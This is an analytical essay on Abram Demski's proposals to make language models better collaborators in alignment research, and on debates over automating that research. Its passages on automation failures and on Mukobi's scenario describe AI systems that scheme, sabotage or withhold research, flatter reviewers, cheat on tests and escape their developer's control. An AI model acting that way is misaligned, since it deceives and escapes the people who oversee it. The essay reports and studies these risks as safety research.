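# Abram Demski's argument for making language models reliable assistants in alignment research

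## What Demski argued in 2024

In April 2024 the researcher Abram Demski proposed that developers make language models more useful for AI safety research than for research that makes AI more powerful, and that they treat this as a safety measure in its own right. Demski's essay, *LLMs for Alignment Research*, appeared on 4 April on the AI Alignment Forum, where people in the field post and criticise each other's work.

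A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that its developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to act as an assistant. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It is part of safety research, which includes any research that aims to reduce the risks from AI. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Demski wanted to use LLM assistants to achieve differential progress, which means advancing safety research faster than capabilities research.

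Demski's field is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and when one can trust another. At the time, Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and left later that year. Much of the work in agent foundations consists of definitions and theorems, so Demski wanted an assistant to help turn a vague idea about agents into mathematics. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey, lists Demski under agent foundations and links to the 2024 essay, apparently as a partial critique of using AI-generated data for alignment.

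### The argument step by step

Mukobi's (2023) story *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* prompted the essay. It imagines a government briefing in January 2025, after a disaster. In the story, Google DeepMind automates about half of its AI research by August 2024, which doubles its pace, and later automates 80% and then 90%. By December its capabilities are advancing dozens or perhaps hundreds of times faster than human labour alone would allow. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build better AI systems over repeated generations. Safety research gets no comparable boost. Methods for looking inside models improve a little but still cannot detect deception in the largest ones, and in late December a model escapes its developer's control.

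Mukobi called the story hasty and speculative, and expected most of its guesses to be wrong. Demski took from it only the asymmetry, in which LLMs speed up capabilities research and safety research falls behind, and thought the real situation already uncomfortably similar. The essay does not number its steps, but the argument comes apart into five claims:

1. LLMs already speed up some research.
2. They help with programming more than with technical safety work.
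3. If capabilities research keeps accelerating and safety research does not keep up, the result is dangerous.
4. Targeted work on the models can narrow the difference.
5. Narrowing it is therefore a safety priority, for the models that the public uses as well as for work inside the leading labs.

The thesis is about whether a model helps safety researchers more than capabilities researchers, so a model could satisfy it while making many mistakes, or fail it while making none. Reliability became central to Demski's argument only in February 2025, when Demski turned to "slop", AI output that looks right at first glance but is wrong or empty on inspection.

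The 2024 essay mentions false output only in passing. When Demski asked Claude or GPT-4 for papers on a very niche topic, they usually produced plausible references to papers that did not exist. Most people call this hallucination, but Demski now prefers "confabulation", meaning a model's production of plausible but false statements. Demski was fairly relaxed about it in 2024, reasoning that if an LLM is a very good prior distribution over what people might say, then filling a gap with something plausible is good performance, and the remedy is to supply the missing facts. A prior distribution here is an estimate of how likely each piece of text is before specific facts correct it.

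Demski gives less support for the danger of a widening gap than for the other four claims. He relies on Mukobi's story, which illustrates the danger but gives no evidence for it. The essay was written for readers who already fear that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and they will accept the point. Demski also doesn't argue separately for including public models. One reason to include them is that safety researchers outside the labs have no other models to work with. But a lab can decide which of its own teams gets a tool first, whereas a public model goes to everybody, so any safety advantage has to come from what the model is good at.

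The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth claim, that targeted work can narrow the difference. In support, Demski argued that people already used these models so widely that the world had gambled on their safety anyway, and that careful use of them for research need not add much to the risk. Nobody had exhausted the obvious steps, such as better prompts, further training on safety work, or linking an LLM to software that checks proofs. Demski also had a plan to pair safety researchers with engineers, and preferred collaboration to an automated alignment researcher (an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment research with little human direction). But Demski called the plan a personal vision and did not want the main point to depend on it.

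Demski based his argument partly on his experience with Claude, which Anthropic had trained with Constitutional AI, a method that guides training with a written set of principles. He found that in long conversations about alignment, Claude kept proposing Constitutional AI as the answer to whatever problem they were discussing. Demski had heard privately that Anthropic only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself. If so, a modest amount of training had affected Claude's behavior in conversations that no one had trained it for, and safety researchers might get a similar effect from a modest amount of their own material. Demski later used the word "coherence" to mean that a model's knowledge, values and reasons carry over consistently from one context to another. A commenter replied that the training method itself instils enthusiasm for the constitution. Demski answered that the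 effect was still unintentional.

The anecdote supports less than it seems to. It shows that a fact and an attitude spread, since Claude correctly identified Constitutional AI as an alignment idea and was enthusiastic about it. But by Demski's own account, Claude's arguments might be incoherent, and better arguments were what Demski was missing.

### One researcher's experience

Demski based the claim of a gap between the models' usefulness for programming and for safety work on personal experience, and said that no systematic experiments supported it. Demski called for a more systematic study of what the models can and cannot do for safety research. Most of the experience was with versions of Claude before Claude 3. GPT-4 had seemed worse than Claude 2 for safety research. Claude 3 seemed somewhat better, but Demski supposed that its programming had improved by a similar amount, so the gap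 would remain. All these models are far behind the ones in use by late 2026.

When a model wrote junk code, Demski could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked. In an unfamiliar language or library, this could be quicker than coding alone. But conversations about technical safety work produced what Demski called "garbage". The models enthusiastically agreed with whatever Demski said and summarized it, without adding new insight or useful criticism. When Claude did attempt structured reasoning, the reasoning was usually wrong, "based more on vibes than logic".

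The two tasks are comparable because both turn ordinary language into formal language. A programmer turns a description of what a program should do into code, and a mathematical philosopher turns a description of, say, trust between two agents into axioms. On this view, the main difference is the target language, so it is a little surprising that a model can manage one task but struggle with the other.

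Demski admitted that programming is a rough proxy for help with capabilities research, which weakens his argument. One commenter pointed out that many people who work on safety also do a lot of fairly normal machine learning and mathematics. A model that writes good code helps them too. The gap Demski felt is probably widest in conceptual work such as agent foundations, and it may be small or absent for a safety researcher who mainly runs experiments.

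The way Demski used the models may also explain some of the disappointment. When a commenter asked about prompts, Demski described typing many pages of thoughts, pressing enter now and then, and skimming or ignoring the replies because they were bad. Explicit requests to outline the ideas or turn them into mathematics mostly got boring and bad answers. Another commenter had no success with long conversations on any topic, but found it useful to ask a single technical question several times in different words. Demski agreed that it would help to name a concrete task that Claude could not do.

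### Other explanations for the gap

Demski had put the puzzle to several people. Some reacted with alarm, saying that if a model could do that sort of research, we would all be dead. On this view, alignment research demands so much intelligence that any system capable of it would already be dangerous. Demski replied that people with a similar mindset would have said the same of programming a few years earlier. This is a fair objection to confident predictions of this kind, since people have misjudged before which tasks only a dangerous system could do. But it does not show that a system could do alignment research without being dangerous.

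A more mundane explanation is that the models had been trained on far less mathematical philosophy than code. Demski thought this might matter but was not sure how much. Commenters were more convinced, and described a chatbot that partly made up for the shortage by looking up passages in a collection of alignment writing before it answered. Demski's proposal is more promising if scarce data is the main cause, because safety researchers can supply the data themselves and much of it would be of little use to anyone else.

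Another possibility is that mathematical philosophy is harder than programming. Demski accepted this as part of the explanation but asked what makes it harder, given how alike the two tasks are. His description of programming suggests one answer. Bad code fails when someone runs it, and the failure shows the user what to complain about next, whereas a bad formalisation of trust can look sound on the page. Proof-checking software would catch an invalid step in a proof, but it cannot check whether the axioms capture the original idea, and that is often the whole difficulty in agent foundations.

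The explanation that most weakens Demski's argument is in a footnote, where he noted that LLMs help beginners more than experts, citing a 2023 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An experienced programmer can already write the code that a model offers, with fewer errors, while a beginner has much to gain. The same should hold in safety research, where newcomers probably get far more from a model than Demski did. So models might have helped Demski more with programming than with safety research only because he is less skilled at programming.

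Demski raised the possibility and did not rule it out. If it is right, his experience is weak evidence about how models handle the two fields, and an expert programmer who was new to alignment might have reported the opposite. A study could test this by having beginners and experts in both fields try the same models. Without one, the second claim in the argument is a reasonable suspicion, with more support for expert conceptual work than for safety research in general.

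### Equal help for unequal numbers

A commenter raised a different problem. Collaborative models that multiply everyone's efforts equally might still be a net loss, because people put more effort into capabilities than into safety. Demski agreed with this worry.

In an invented example, 10 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers each produce one unit of work a year.

| Effect of the assistant | Safety work | Capabilities work | Ratio | Gap |
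|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 100 | 1 to 10 | 90 |
| Doubles capabilities work only | 10 | 200 | 1 to 20 | 190 |
| Doubles both | 20 | 200 | 1 to 10 | 180 |
| Triples safety work, doubles capabilities work | 30 | 200 | 1 to 6.7 | 170 |

When the assistant makes all 110 people twice as productive, the ratio stays the same and the absolute gap doubles, from 90 units to 180. Suppose safety researchers need 100 units of work to make AI safe, and AI becomes dangerous after 1,000 units of capabilities work. Both happen in year ten without the assistant and in year five with it, so the safety work still finishes just as AI becomes dangerous. The speedup does harm if something else matters that the assistant does not speed up, such as passing a law, which a government would have five years to do instead of ten. It also does harm if the gap itself is dangerous.

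The choice of measure, ratio or gap, makes a large difference to what Demski's proposal would have to achieve. In the last row of the table, the assistant is comparatively more useful for safety, as the thesis requires, and the ratio improves. Yet the gap is still almost twice what it was with no assistant. To hold the gap at 90 while capabilities work doubles, the assistant would have to make each safety researcher eleven times as productive. Demski replied that the models should put a specific emphasis on accelerating safety research. That is the right direction on either measure, but he did not say how much emphasis would be enough.

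Another commenter doubted that such an emphasis was possible. People who plan data centres would also like an AI that can think through complex topics with them, so to the commenter the proposal looked like building generally useful AI and hoping that well-meaning people would use it first. Demski rejected that description of the main idea, arguing that training on feedback from safety researchers would mostly improve what those researchers asked for, and that the project would include checking that it did. Demski conceded that the tools for giving such feedback could serve any field, and that the objection did apply to teaching models to work with proof-checking software, which was a more general gain in capability. That last concession is awkward because researchers in Demski's own field were among those who stood to gain most from such a model.

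## Assisting researchers or automating them

Demski's essay also favored AI collaborators over automated alignment researchers. A collaborator works with a researcher, who decides what to work on and judges each step, whereas an automated alignment researcher takes a request and delivers a result. Demski thought that AI companies and their customers were drifting towards automation.

Demski's example came from his brother, who told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game. Bing immediately gave him a reasonable list of things to think about. But his brother had a very specific idea and hadn't finished explaining it, so the advice was too generic. Asking what kind of game he had in mind would have been more useful. Demski compared the chatbot to a nervous intern who rushes off to write a report at the slightest hint of a request. *LLMs for Alignment Research*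 also cites a video comparing two programs for novelists. The video's maker thought Sudowrite, which comes close to writing the book at the click of a button, was less useful to authors than the more collaborative NovelCrafter.

Demski gave three reasons for the drift toward automation. The first is that automation is often easier to train. A developer can train a model to generate whole pictures from a collection of finished ones, while a model that helps an artist edit may need data that is harder to get. Automation is also easier to imagine. Anyone can picture a button that does what they want, but a good collaborator needs a more complex interface and some knowledge of how experts work. The third reason is that automation appeals to the people who control budgets. The brother was a programmer whose boss couldn't wait to push a button and get code, but the brother worked more closely with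 the code and could see the problems with that. These reasons explain why automation is popular, but they don't show that it is worse for research.

Demski's preference also reflected a different idea of alignment. Many people take alignment to mean that an AI absorbs human values and then acts on them. Some people Demski knew had moved to a view called capabilitarianism, in which aligned AI increases human agency, or people's ability to decide and act for themselves. The name is related to the capability approach in philosophy, not to capabilities research. Demski contrasted wikis, which people use for their own purposes, with social media, which keeps them scrolling. He thought this view had fewer ways to go wrong but admitted that it was less clear than the older one. For example, it is hard to say whether a researcher who accepts a model's proof without reading it gains agency, because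 the researcher gets a result but loses some control.

### OpenAI's plan and the independence argument

Demski's main example of automation was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023 and promised a fifth of its computing power. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. It planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research at about human level, then use that system to solve the rest of the problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, discussed the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

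The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, a month after Demski's essay, and the company dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic. But *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a later defence of automating alignment research, describes it as the main plan of many AI companies.

Demski objected that a team whose main approach to alignment is using AI to speed up alignment research can lose sight of the problem it is trying to solve. Demski compared this to solving for X in "use AI to accelerate X", since nothing outside the plan determines what X is. The team could keep improving its research assistants, judging them by how well they help to build research assistants, without making progress on what makes an AI safe. Demski proposed that developers instead make LLMs useful to alignment researchers who have a different main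 approach. Those researchers would bring their own problems and could tell whether the models helped.

Demski did not think OpenAI's team wanted to remove humans entirely. Nor does his argument show that the team's plan was empty, because building a trustworthy automated researcher would have required aligning that system first, which is a definite problem with known methods to try. The argument has more force against a whole field that works this way. If everyone in alignment works on automation, there are few independent ideas to speed up, and few people can check the results against their own work.

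### The case for automation

Leike (2022) gives the clearest reasoning behind OpenAI's plan in an earlier blog post, *alignment mvp*. He proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Humans may be unable to find a complete solution to alignment themselves, but with such a system they may not have to. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Leike also found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to come up with one, and wondered what the best of a million AI-generated ideas would look like. At the time, the field had more good projects than people to work on them, and automation would let organisations use computing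 power to do research.

This partly answers the independence argument, because if people can recognise good research when they see it, nobody has to settle in advance which research to speed up. Leike added that if people can't recognise a good proposal, they will also struggle to adopt good ones from humans. A commenter objected that selecting the ideas that look best to a reviewer also selects ideas that fool the reviewer. Leike doubted that people could reliably reject every bad proposal on their own, but was fairly optimistic that they could with help from AI.

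Another commenter thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly, but still wanted people to do a lot of it themselves, partly because the experience would help them recognise progress and train automated researchers. The commenter was more favourable to automation than Demski but gave a similar reason for researchers to keep working on problems of their own.

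The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defended automation at greater length. He set the bar at AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The main reason to want such AI is speed. If AI accelerates capabilities research while safety research depends on slow and scarce humans, they will probably run out of time unless alignment is easy or someone slows capabilities research. Demski worried about the same imbalance but wanted to correct it by making human researchers more productive.

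Carlsmith divided research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they can check whether a number, such as a model's test score, went up. In what Carlsmith called normal science, they can use experiments or mathematical proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and they have a weaker record of reaching agreement. A lot of alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about automating it. Automated experimenters could then test better ways to evaluate conceptual research. But Carlsmith counted theories of agency as conceptual research, so he was least optimistic about Demski's own field. The two may disagree partly because they have different research in mind.

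In comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader argued that normal science needs conceptual work too, so companies will have a commercial reason to make AI good at it. Carlsmith agreed, if the reader meant conceptual thinking in general, but his own category covered only work that nobody can check with experiments or formal methods.

Carlsmith also listed many ways that automation could fail:

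| Failure | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The AI isn't good enough | It can't match top human experts at alignment research |
| The AI schemes | It secretly seeks power, and sabotages its research or withholds its best work |
| People can't evaluate the research | The AI flatters them or cheats on tests, or they don't know what to make of its work |
| Data is scarce | The field is young and has few good examples and few experts to give feedback |
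| Nobody puts in the effort | Developers neglect the tedious work that each task needs, such as building interfaces |
| The AI does too little research | It is good enough, but developers give it too little time, money or computing power |
| Research isn't enough | No amount of research at the level of top human experts would solve the problem |

A collaborator would face some of the same problems. Demski's version depends on a lot of tedious engineering and on feedback from a few experts, and a collaborator can also flatter the researcher. The advantage of a collaborator is that the researcher follows the work and can stop it at the first mistake, though this limits the work to the researcher's pace.

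Carlsmith suggested a compromise in which the AI works ahead while humans evaluate its output and intervene only if they find a problem. A commenter replied that if the process requires humans, extra computing power can't quickly produce much more research, which was the reason to automate. This is a serious difficulty for conceptual research, where checking an argument may take an expert as long as producing one. The compromise also relies on humans noticing the problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead to convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no AI schemes.

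Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) also gives some support to a middle position. Africa argued that AI was rapidly automating the technical work, and that the main bottleneck was turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which directions matter. AI could suggest formalisations, but humans still had to judge whether they captured the right concern. Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months (by September 2027). If this is right, conceptual researchers need a collaborator for now, while much more of the experimental work can be automated.

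### How a collaborator would learn

Demski proposed building a collaborator by pairing safety researchers with engineers. The engineers would make tools, and the researchers would use them in their work and give feedback. The pairing could be between two people or two organisations. The result might be an assistant for many kinds of safety researcher, which Demski compared to a wiki for the field. Experts would maintain both its knowledge and its style of conversation.

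Demski sees confabulation as what happens when a model has a good prior distribution but lacks specific facts, which explains why expert feedback might work. An LLM will usually name the right paper on a famous topic because it assigns that paper a much higher probability than any alternative. On a niche topic, it may assign many invented titles about the same probability as the real one, so it produces one of them unless someone has supplied the missing facts. Demski thought a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button conveyed far too little information and taught the model to please users without putting them in control.

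He therefore sketched a tool for more specific feedback. Suppose a researcher asks for papers on how an agent can trust its future self, and the model lists five, two of which don't exist. In this invented case, the tool would work as follows:

1. The researcher highlights one of the false references.
2. The tool suggests several corrections, and the researcher selects "this paper does not exist" and adds a real paper that the model missed.
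3. The tool drafts rules to prevent similar errors, and the researcher chooses "do not give references".
4. The tool previews the effects of the rule. The model now refuses to name even a standard textbook.
5. The researcher changes the rule to "give references, but mark any that you cannot confirm", checks a new preview and accepts it.

The real paper fills one gap in the model's knowledge, while the rule affects its answers on every topic. Demski wanted experts to provide both kinds of feedback. But the rule only works if the model can identify doubtful references, and a model that produces plausible text may not be able to do that.

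The preview matters because training can have unintended effects. Demski's main example was Claude's unprompted enthusiasm for Constitutional AI. He also remembered Claude passionately defending understanding neural networks "weight by weight" over more theoretical approaches. He wondered whether Claude had learned from people to defend its own background, or had inferred that someone who explains an idea in depth probably likes it. Either way, a collaborator that favours its developer's methods would be a poor partner for researchers who are valuable because their approach is different.

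Model size was also a practical obstacle. Demski had the impression that a fairly small amount of text could update a model, but that new knowledge spread well only in models with more than about 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. In 2024, small groups could afford to train models with about 8 billion parameters, but he believed they could not train the larger ones without a big developer's help.

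In reply to the commenter who saw the proposal as "building very generally useful AI" for the good side to use first, Demski had conceded that a feedback tool could serve any field. But he thought such tools would make it only slightly harder for companies to decide when a model should refuse to help, a problem they already had. He also thought the commenter's description fitted automation better, since that approach advances general capabilities and then applies them to safety.

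*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* describes a similar choice. Developers can try to build AI that is better at alignment research than at capabilities research, or they can build AI that is better at capabilities research and use it only for alignment. The second option would take strong security and discipline, because companies have commercial reasons to use a powerful research tool for everything. Leike conceded in 2022 that a system much like the minimal viable product might speed up AI progress more than alignment. But Leike expected machine learning research to become automated anyway, in which case the product would not change the overall pace and would be a clear gain for safety. The gain would be less certain if the product brought that automation forward.

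### A partial test with a model as the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a small amount of detailed feedback can improve a model's alignment research. They used about 360 project proposals from two training programmes for safety researchers. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best initial experiment. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the feedback in place of a human expert.

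Since experts could not read every plan, Ye and Benton trained a second copy of Haiku to imitate the expert's written assessments and used it as a grader during training. As training went on, they collected new assessments of Haiku's latest plans and updated the grader. Without these updates, Haiku eventually learns to write plans that get higher scores from the grader but worse assessments from the expert.

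For comparison, they trained Haiku directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised its score by 18 points, which they treated as the maximum possible gain. A grader with no expert feedback achieved 39% of that gain. Adding guidance based on the feedback to the grader's instructions did no better, at about 35%. Training the grader on the full written assessments achieved the whole gain with about a tenth as many assessments.

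Written feedback also mattered in a separate experiment on short stories, which used different models. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores soon became unreliable, even after updates. A grader that learned from the written comments alone did as well as one that also saw the scores. This supports Demski's view that experts should explain what is wrong with an answer instead of just rating it.

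However, the method needed a lot of feedback. Even the version that achieved the whole gain on alignment plans with less feedback started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 in each later round. If a human expert spent 20 minutes on each, the first 3,000 would take 25 forty-hour weeks. That is a lot of work for a small field, although a large lab could manage it.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they measured success by the expert model's score, so a plan that merely looked good to Opus would count as an improvement. They tested only alignment plans and short stories, so the results don't show whether the same training would have improved Haiku's plans for capabilities experiments just as much, and Demski's thesis depends on that comparison.

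## Why convincing errors matter, and whether fixing them favours safety

In February 2025 Demski returned to the subject in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, which argues that language models tend strongly to give convincing answers over correct ones, and that this could become a big problem. A convincing error can do more harm than an obvious one because it can mislead a whole lab, rather than just waste one researcher's time.

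### How slop could lead to disaster

Demski took the danger from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who had argued that the typical route to catastrophe runs through slop rather than scheming. Wentworth did not expect the first AI systems that transform research to cause most of the risk themselves. The risk comes from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and the earlier systems matter because people will use them to work out how to align it. In the passages that Demski quotes, this goes wrong as follows:

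1. A lab builds an AI that can greatly speed up research.
2. The lab's alignment team asks it how to align superintelligence.
3. The AI produces a proposal that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
4. The team doesn't notice. It can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and all its experience is with weaker systems.
5. The lab adopts the proposal and speeds up recursive self-improvement. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late.

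Nobody in this story intends harm, and the first AI doesn't scheme. But the lab could still rely on worthless safety measures and build a later AI that does.

The third step depends on models making this kind of error, and Demski offered his own experience as evidence that they do. When he described a technical problem and asked for a solution, he got a proof that looked plausible but assumed its conclusion in one of its steps. For instance, a circular proof that an agent can trust its successor might state early on that the successor will only do what the agent would approve of, which is most of what trust means.

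Demski found it strange that models reached the conclusions of proofs through clever but invalid arguments. Most proofs in a model's training data consist of valid steps, so he would have expected a struggling model to write valid steps and then fail to reach the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1. He thought models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming truthful.

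The experience has another possible explanation. A good mathematician's mistakes are harder to find than a beginner's because the obvious ones are gone. To show that models are biased towards convincing answers, someone would have to measure how often they make mistakes as well as how long the mistakes take to find. Demski could catch mistakes in a proof by asking for a version that a computer can check. By late 2026, leading models could write such proofs for very hard theorems, but no program can check a plan for aligning superintelligence in the same way.

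### Four properties of a coherent model

Demski's remedy was to make models more coherent, and he named four properties to show what he meant. The examples in the table are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values that apply everywhere | What the model knows about ethics also guides tasks that seem unrelated to ethics | A model that can explain why cheating is wrong doesn't rig a test to make its code pass |
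| Beliefs that carry across contexts | The model uses what it knows wherever it is relevant | A model that can state that a theorem holds only for finite sets doesn't apply it to an infinite one |
| Reasons over rationalizations | The model follows an argument where it leads and corrects its mistakes | Asked to prove a false statement, the model stops at the step it can't justify |
| Knowing the limits of its knowledge | The model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't | Asked for papers on an obscure topic, the model says that it isn't sure of any |

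Demski thought that current models lack the last property because they have a single probability distribution over the next text. A model may give equal odds to "Paris" and "the city of Paris" because both express the same answer, or to "1912" and "1913" because it hasn't learned the correct year. The distribution doesn't naturally distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

A commenter considered most of these properties basic skills that any good researcher should have, and expected AI to beat humans on tests of them within a year or two if enough money was at stake. Demski agreed that the individual goals were not new, but he doubted that scaling up current methods would achieve them. He wanted to understand what causes the failures and design models that avoid them.

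Demski looked to logical induction for a formal account of good reasoning. MIRI researchers introduced this method in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as a price. When a statement has a probability of 70%, a ticket that pays one dollar if it is true costs 70 cents. Computer programs act as traders, and the method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the tickets for a statement and its negation kept costing 90 cents together. A trader could keep buying both and gain ten cents each time, because one of them must pay a dollar, so the method has to correct the prices. It corrects subtler inconsistencies between related statements in the same way.

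Demski wanted guarantees of this sort for AI reasoning, and current reasoning models have none. But the guarantees concern the long run. The algorithm is also far too slow to use directly, so an LLM could only borrow its ideas, and *Anti-Slop Interventions?* doesn't explain how. Demski also acknowledged that people he knew had long considered it risky to borrow them, because doing so might speed up capabilities research.

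### Separating prediction from truth

Later that month, Demski sketched a design in *Dream, Truth, & Good*. When developers turn an LLM into an assistant, they usually train it to be accurate, helpful and harmless all at once. Demski thought that this mixes up different jobs and damages the model's original skill at predicting text. For example, Claude's own voice creeps into the fiction it writes. His design has three layers:

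- **Dream.** This layer predicts text. It represents each author by a vector, a list of numbers that it learns from the author's writing, and it treats dates and other details in a similar way. A user could set these numbers to ask what a certain author might have written in a certain year.
- **Truth.** Developers train one special author vector to stand for an author who knows as much as possible, while preserving the model's ability to write as anyone else.
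- **Good.** Developers train another vector to be helpful, honest and harmless. It uses the truth layer to reason about what is good, and most users would talk only to this one.

A commenter objected that imitating a maximally knowledgeable author would produce more confabulation. If a user asks such a model how many fingers they are holding up behind their back, the model predicts a confident answer such as "three", because an all-knowing author would know. To avoid this, the model would have to imitate an author who knows exactly what the model knows.

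This is a serious problem for the design as Demski described it. But he also wrote that the special vector represents a real author, the AI itself. Training that rewarded the model for admitting ignorance could move the vector toward what the AI knows. The design would then depend on that training, and Demski said little about it except that it would be inspired by logical induction.

In January 2026 he gave a more detailed proposal in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. Developers would label their training data with details such as author and date, teach the model to answer many kinds of query about a text, and penalise answers that don't fit together. If the model can guess the date of an article, it should also be able to write an article for a given date, and Bayes' law relates the two:

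P(date | text) = P(text | date) × P(date) / P(text)

A commenter wondered how this could work when the text gives only a day of the week and a phase of the moon, which aren't enough to determine the exact date. Bayes' law only requires the model to spread its probability over all the dates that fit.

A model should also give the same answer when a question is rephrased, for example when "father's father" replaces "paternal grandfather". Demski also wanted models to preserve the variety in their training data, partly because this would expose confabulation. If a model invents a reference, its answer should vary each time the question is repeated, whereas an answer it has learned should keep the same meaning. The test fails if the model is confidently wrong.

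Demski called this approach "AI alignment through coherence properties" and thought it less dangerous than reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. But a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, so these checks help most when the correct information is already in the model. The essay proposes experiments but reports none.

### Training for truth-seeking

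The researcher Josh Clymer suggested a more conventional remedy in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. Clymer thought people could judge how an AI reaches its conclusions even if they can't judge the conclusions themselves. Developers would ask AI agents to research a question, then score the agents on how well they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. To avoid rewarding flattery, developers would choose questions on which the graders have no firm opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than questions such as whether guns should be legal.

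Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions. If the developers had to decide whether to release a model, for example, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate before advising them. To test the method, developers could withhold all data from after 2020 and see whether the agents forecast later events or rediscover later results, including results in alignment research.

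Clymer discussed three weaknesses. Good habits on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones, and graders may pass on their biases. The agents may also be seriously misaligned, in which case they would only appear to seek the truth.

Clymer and Demski both wanted models guided by reasons, but Clymer relied on training and testing, while Demski wanted a different kind of model. A commenter thought Clymer had misread the critics by taking "slop" to mean work that is simply bad. Clymer answered that agents trained this way would also find subtle mistakes, insofar as humans can. But the mistakes in Wentworth's story are ones that humans can't find. Withheld data would reveal some of these, but only on questions that someone has since answered.

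### Does reducing slop favour safety?

In 2024 Demski wanted to help safety research more than capabilities research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* instead relies on the idea that both kinds of researcher want less slop. Demski therefore suggested that safety researchers might work on the problem and publish their results, although he expected this to speed up capabilities research too.

One commenter tried to fit this into the older framework by suggesting that the work might bring forward abilities that help safety research by three days for each day it brings forward dangerous ones. Another commenter, Demski's main critic in the discussion, thought the ratio was one to one because the helpful and dangerous abilities are the same. In a hypothetical example, helpful abilities would arrive on day 300 and dangerous ones on day 400 without the work.

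| Exchange | Helpful abilities | Dangerous abilities | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Day 300 | Day 400 | 100 days |
| Three days for one | Day 210 | Day 370 | 160 days |
| One day for one | Day 210 | Day 310 | 100 days |

If the ratio is one to one, safety researchers have the same amount of time with the better AI, but everyone loses 90 days of other preparation. Like an assistant that helps all researchers equally, the speedup gives safety no advantage. The critic remarked that alignment researchers who only want better AI could do nothing for six months.

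The critic thought that AI that produces slop is just AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas only sound good, its ideas for self-improvement should have the same fault, and the lab in Wentworth's story would make no progress. The critic also believed that the main thing AI still needed to become superintelligent was the ability to understand complex new subjects correctly and coherently, which is roughly what Demski wanted to add. Companies would have to develop that ability anyway. Developing it sooner would lengthen the time between it and superintelligence only if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, was also holding back progress. The critic thought there was already more than enough computing power.

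Demski replied that labs can quickly test the immediate effects of a change but not its long-term effects. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to its own training. The lab finds within days that 90 of them do nothing and discards them. The other ten raise test scores, but two of those also make later models worse at reporting their own mistakes, and nobody notices for a year. So an AI that produces a lot of slop can still speed up capabilities research while introducing errors whose effects appear later.

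Demski also compared a model's abilities to a landscape with cliffs. The model does very well on tasks that people can easily test, then fails abruptly on slightly different ones without people noticing. He had watched a developer try a tool that builds whole applications from a prompt. The developer first said it was like magic but lost most of the excitement within hours, and concluded that the tool worked well mainly on the simple examples people try first. Demski expected later tools to hide their faults for months or years. With better extrapolation, a model's abilities would decline gradually as tasks became less like the tested ones, giving people more warning. The comparison explains why slop is dangerous, but it doesn't answer the critic's point about timing, and Demski accepted that better extrapolation would probably make abilities grow much faster.

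Another commenter feared that reducing slop would only leave the world with less time. Demski replied that safety and capabilities don't fit on a single scale. He imagined giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who keeps running near cliffs. The shoes would make the teenager faster but would also improve their reactions, perception and wisdom. Demski thought this was a hard choice, but said that anyone who cares more about the teenager reaching adulthood than about prolonging their teenage years should hand over the shoes.

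The answer depends on how much the shoes improve the teenager's judgement, and nobody has comparable figures for AI. As an illustration, suppose the teenager would otherwise meet ten cliffs, with a 10% chance of falling at each. The chance of surviving is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If the shoes double the number of cliffs but cut the risk at each to 2%, the chance of surviving rises to 67%. If they cut the risk only to 6%, it falls to 29%.

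Another commenter asked for a concrete example of something worth publishing. Demski told two stories about an invention called "belief propagation", which makes an LLM use what it knows in almost every context where that knowledge is relevant. In one story, the inventors keep it secret. Two years later, GPT-7 proposes inadequate but superhumanly convincing safety measures, which become standard. Publishing the invention by then achieves nothing because it goes unnoticed, and humans soon go extinct. In the other story, the inventors publish immediately and labs adopt the method. GPT-7 then assesses its safety proposals realistically, and progress is faster but much safer.

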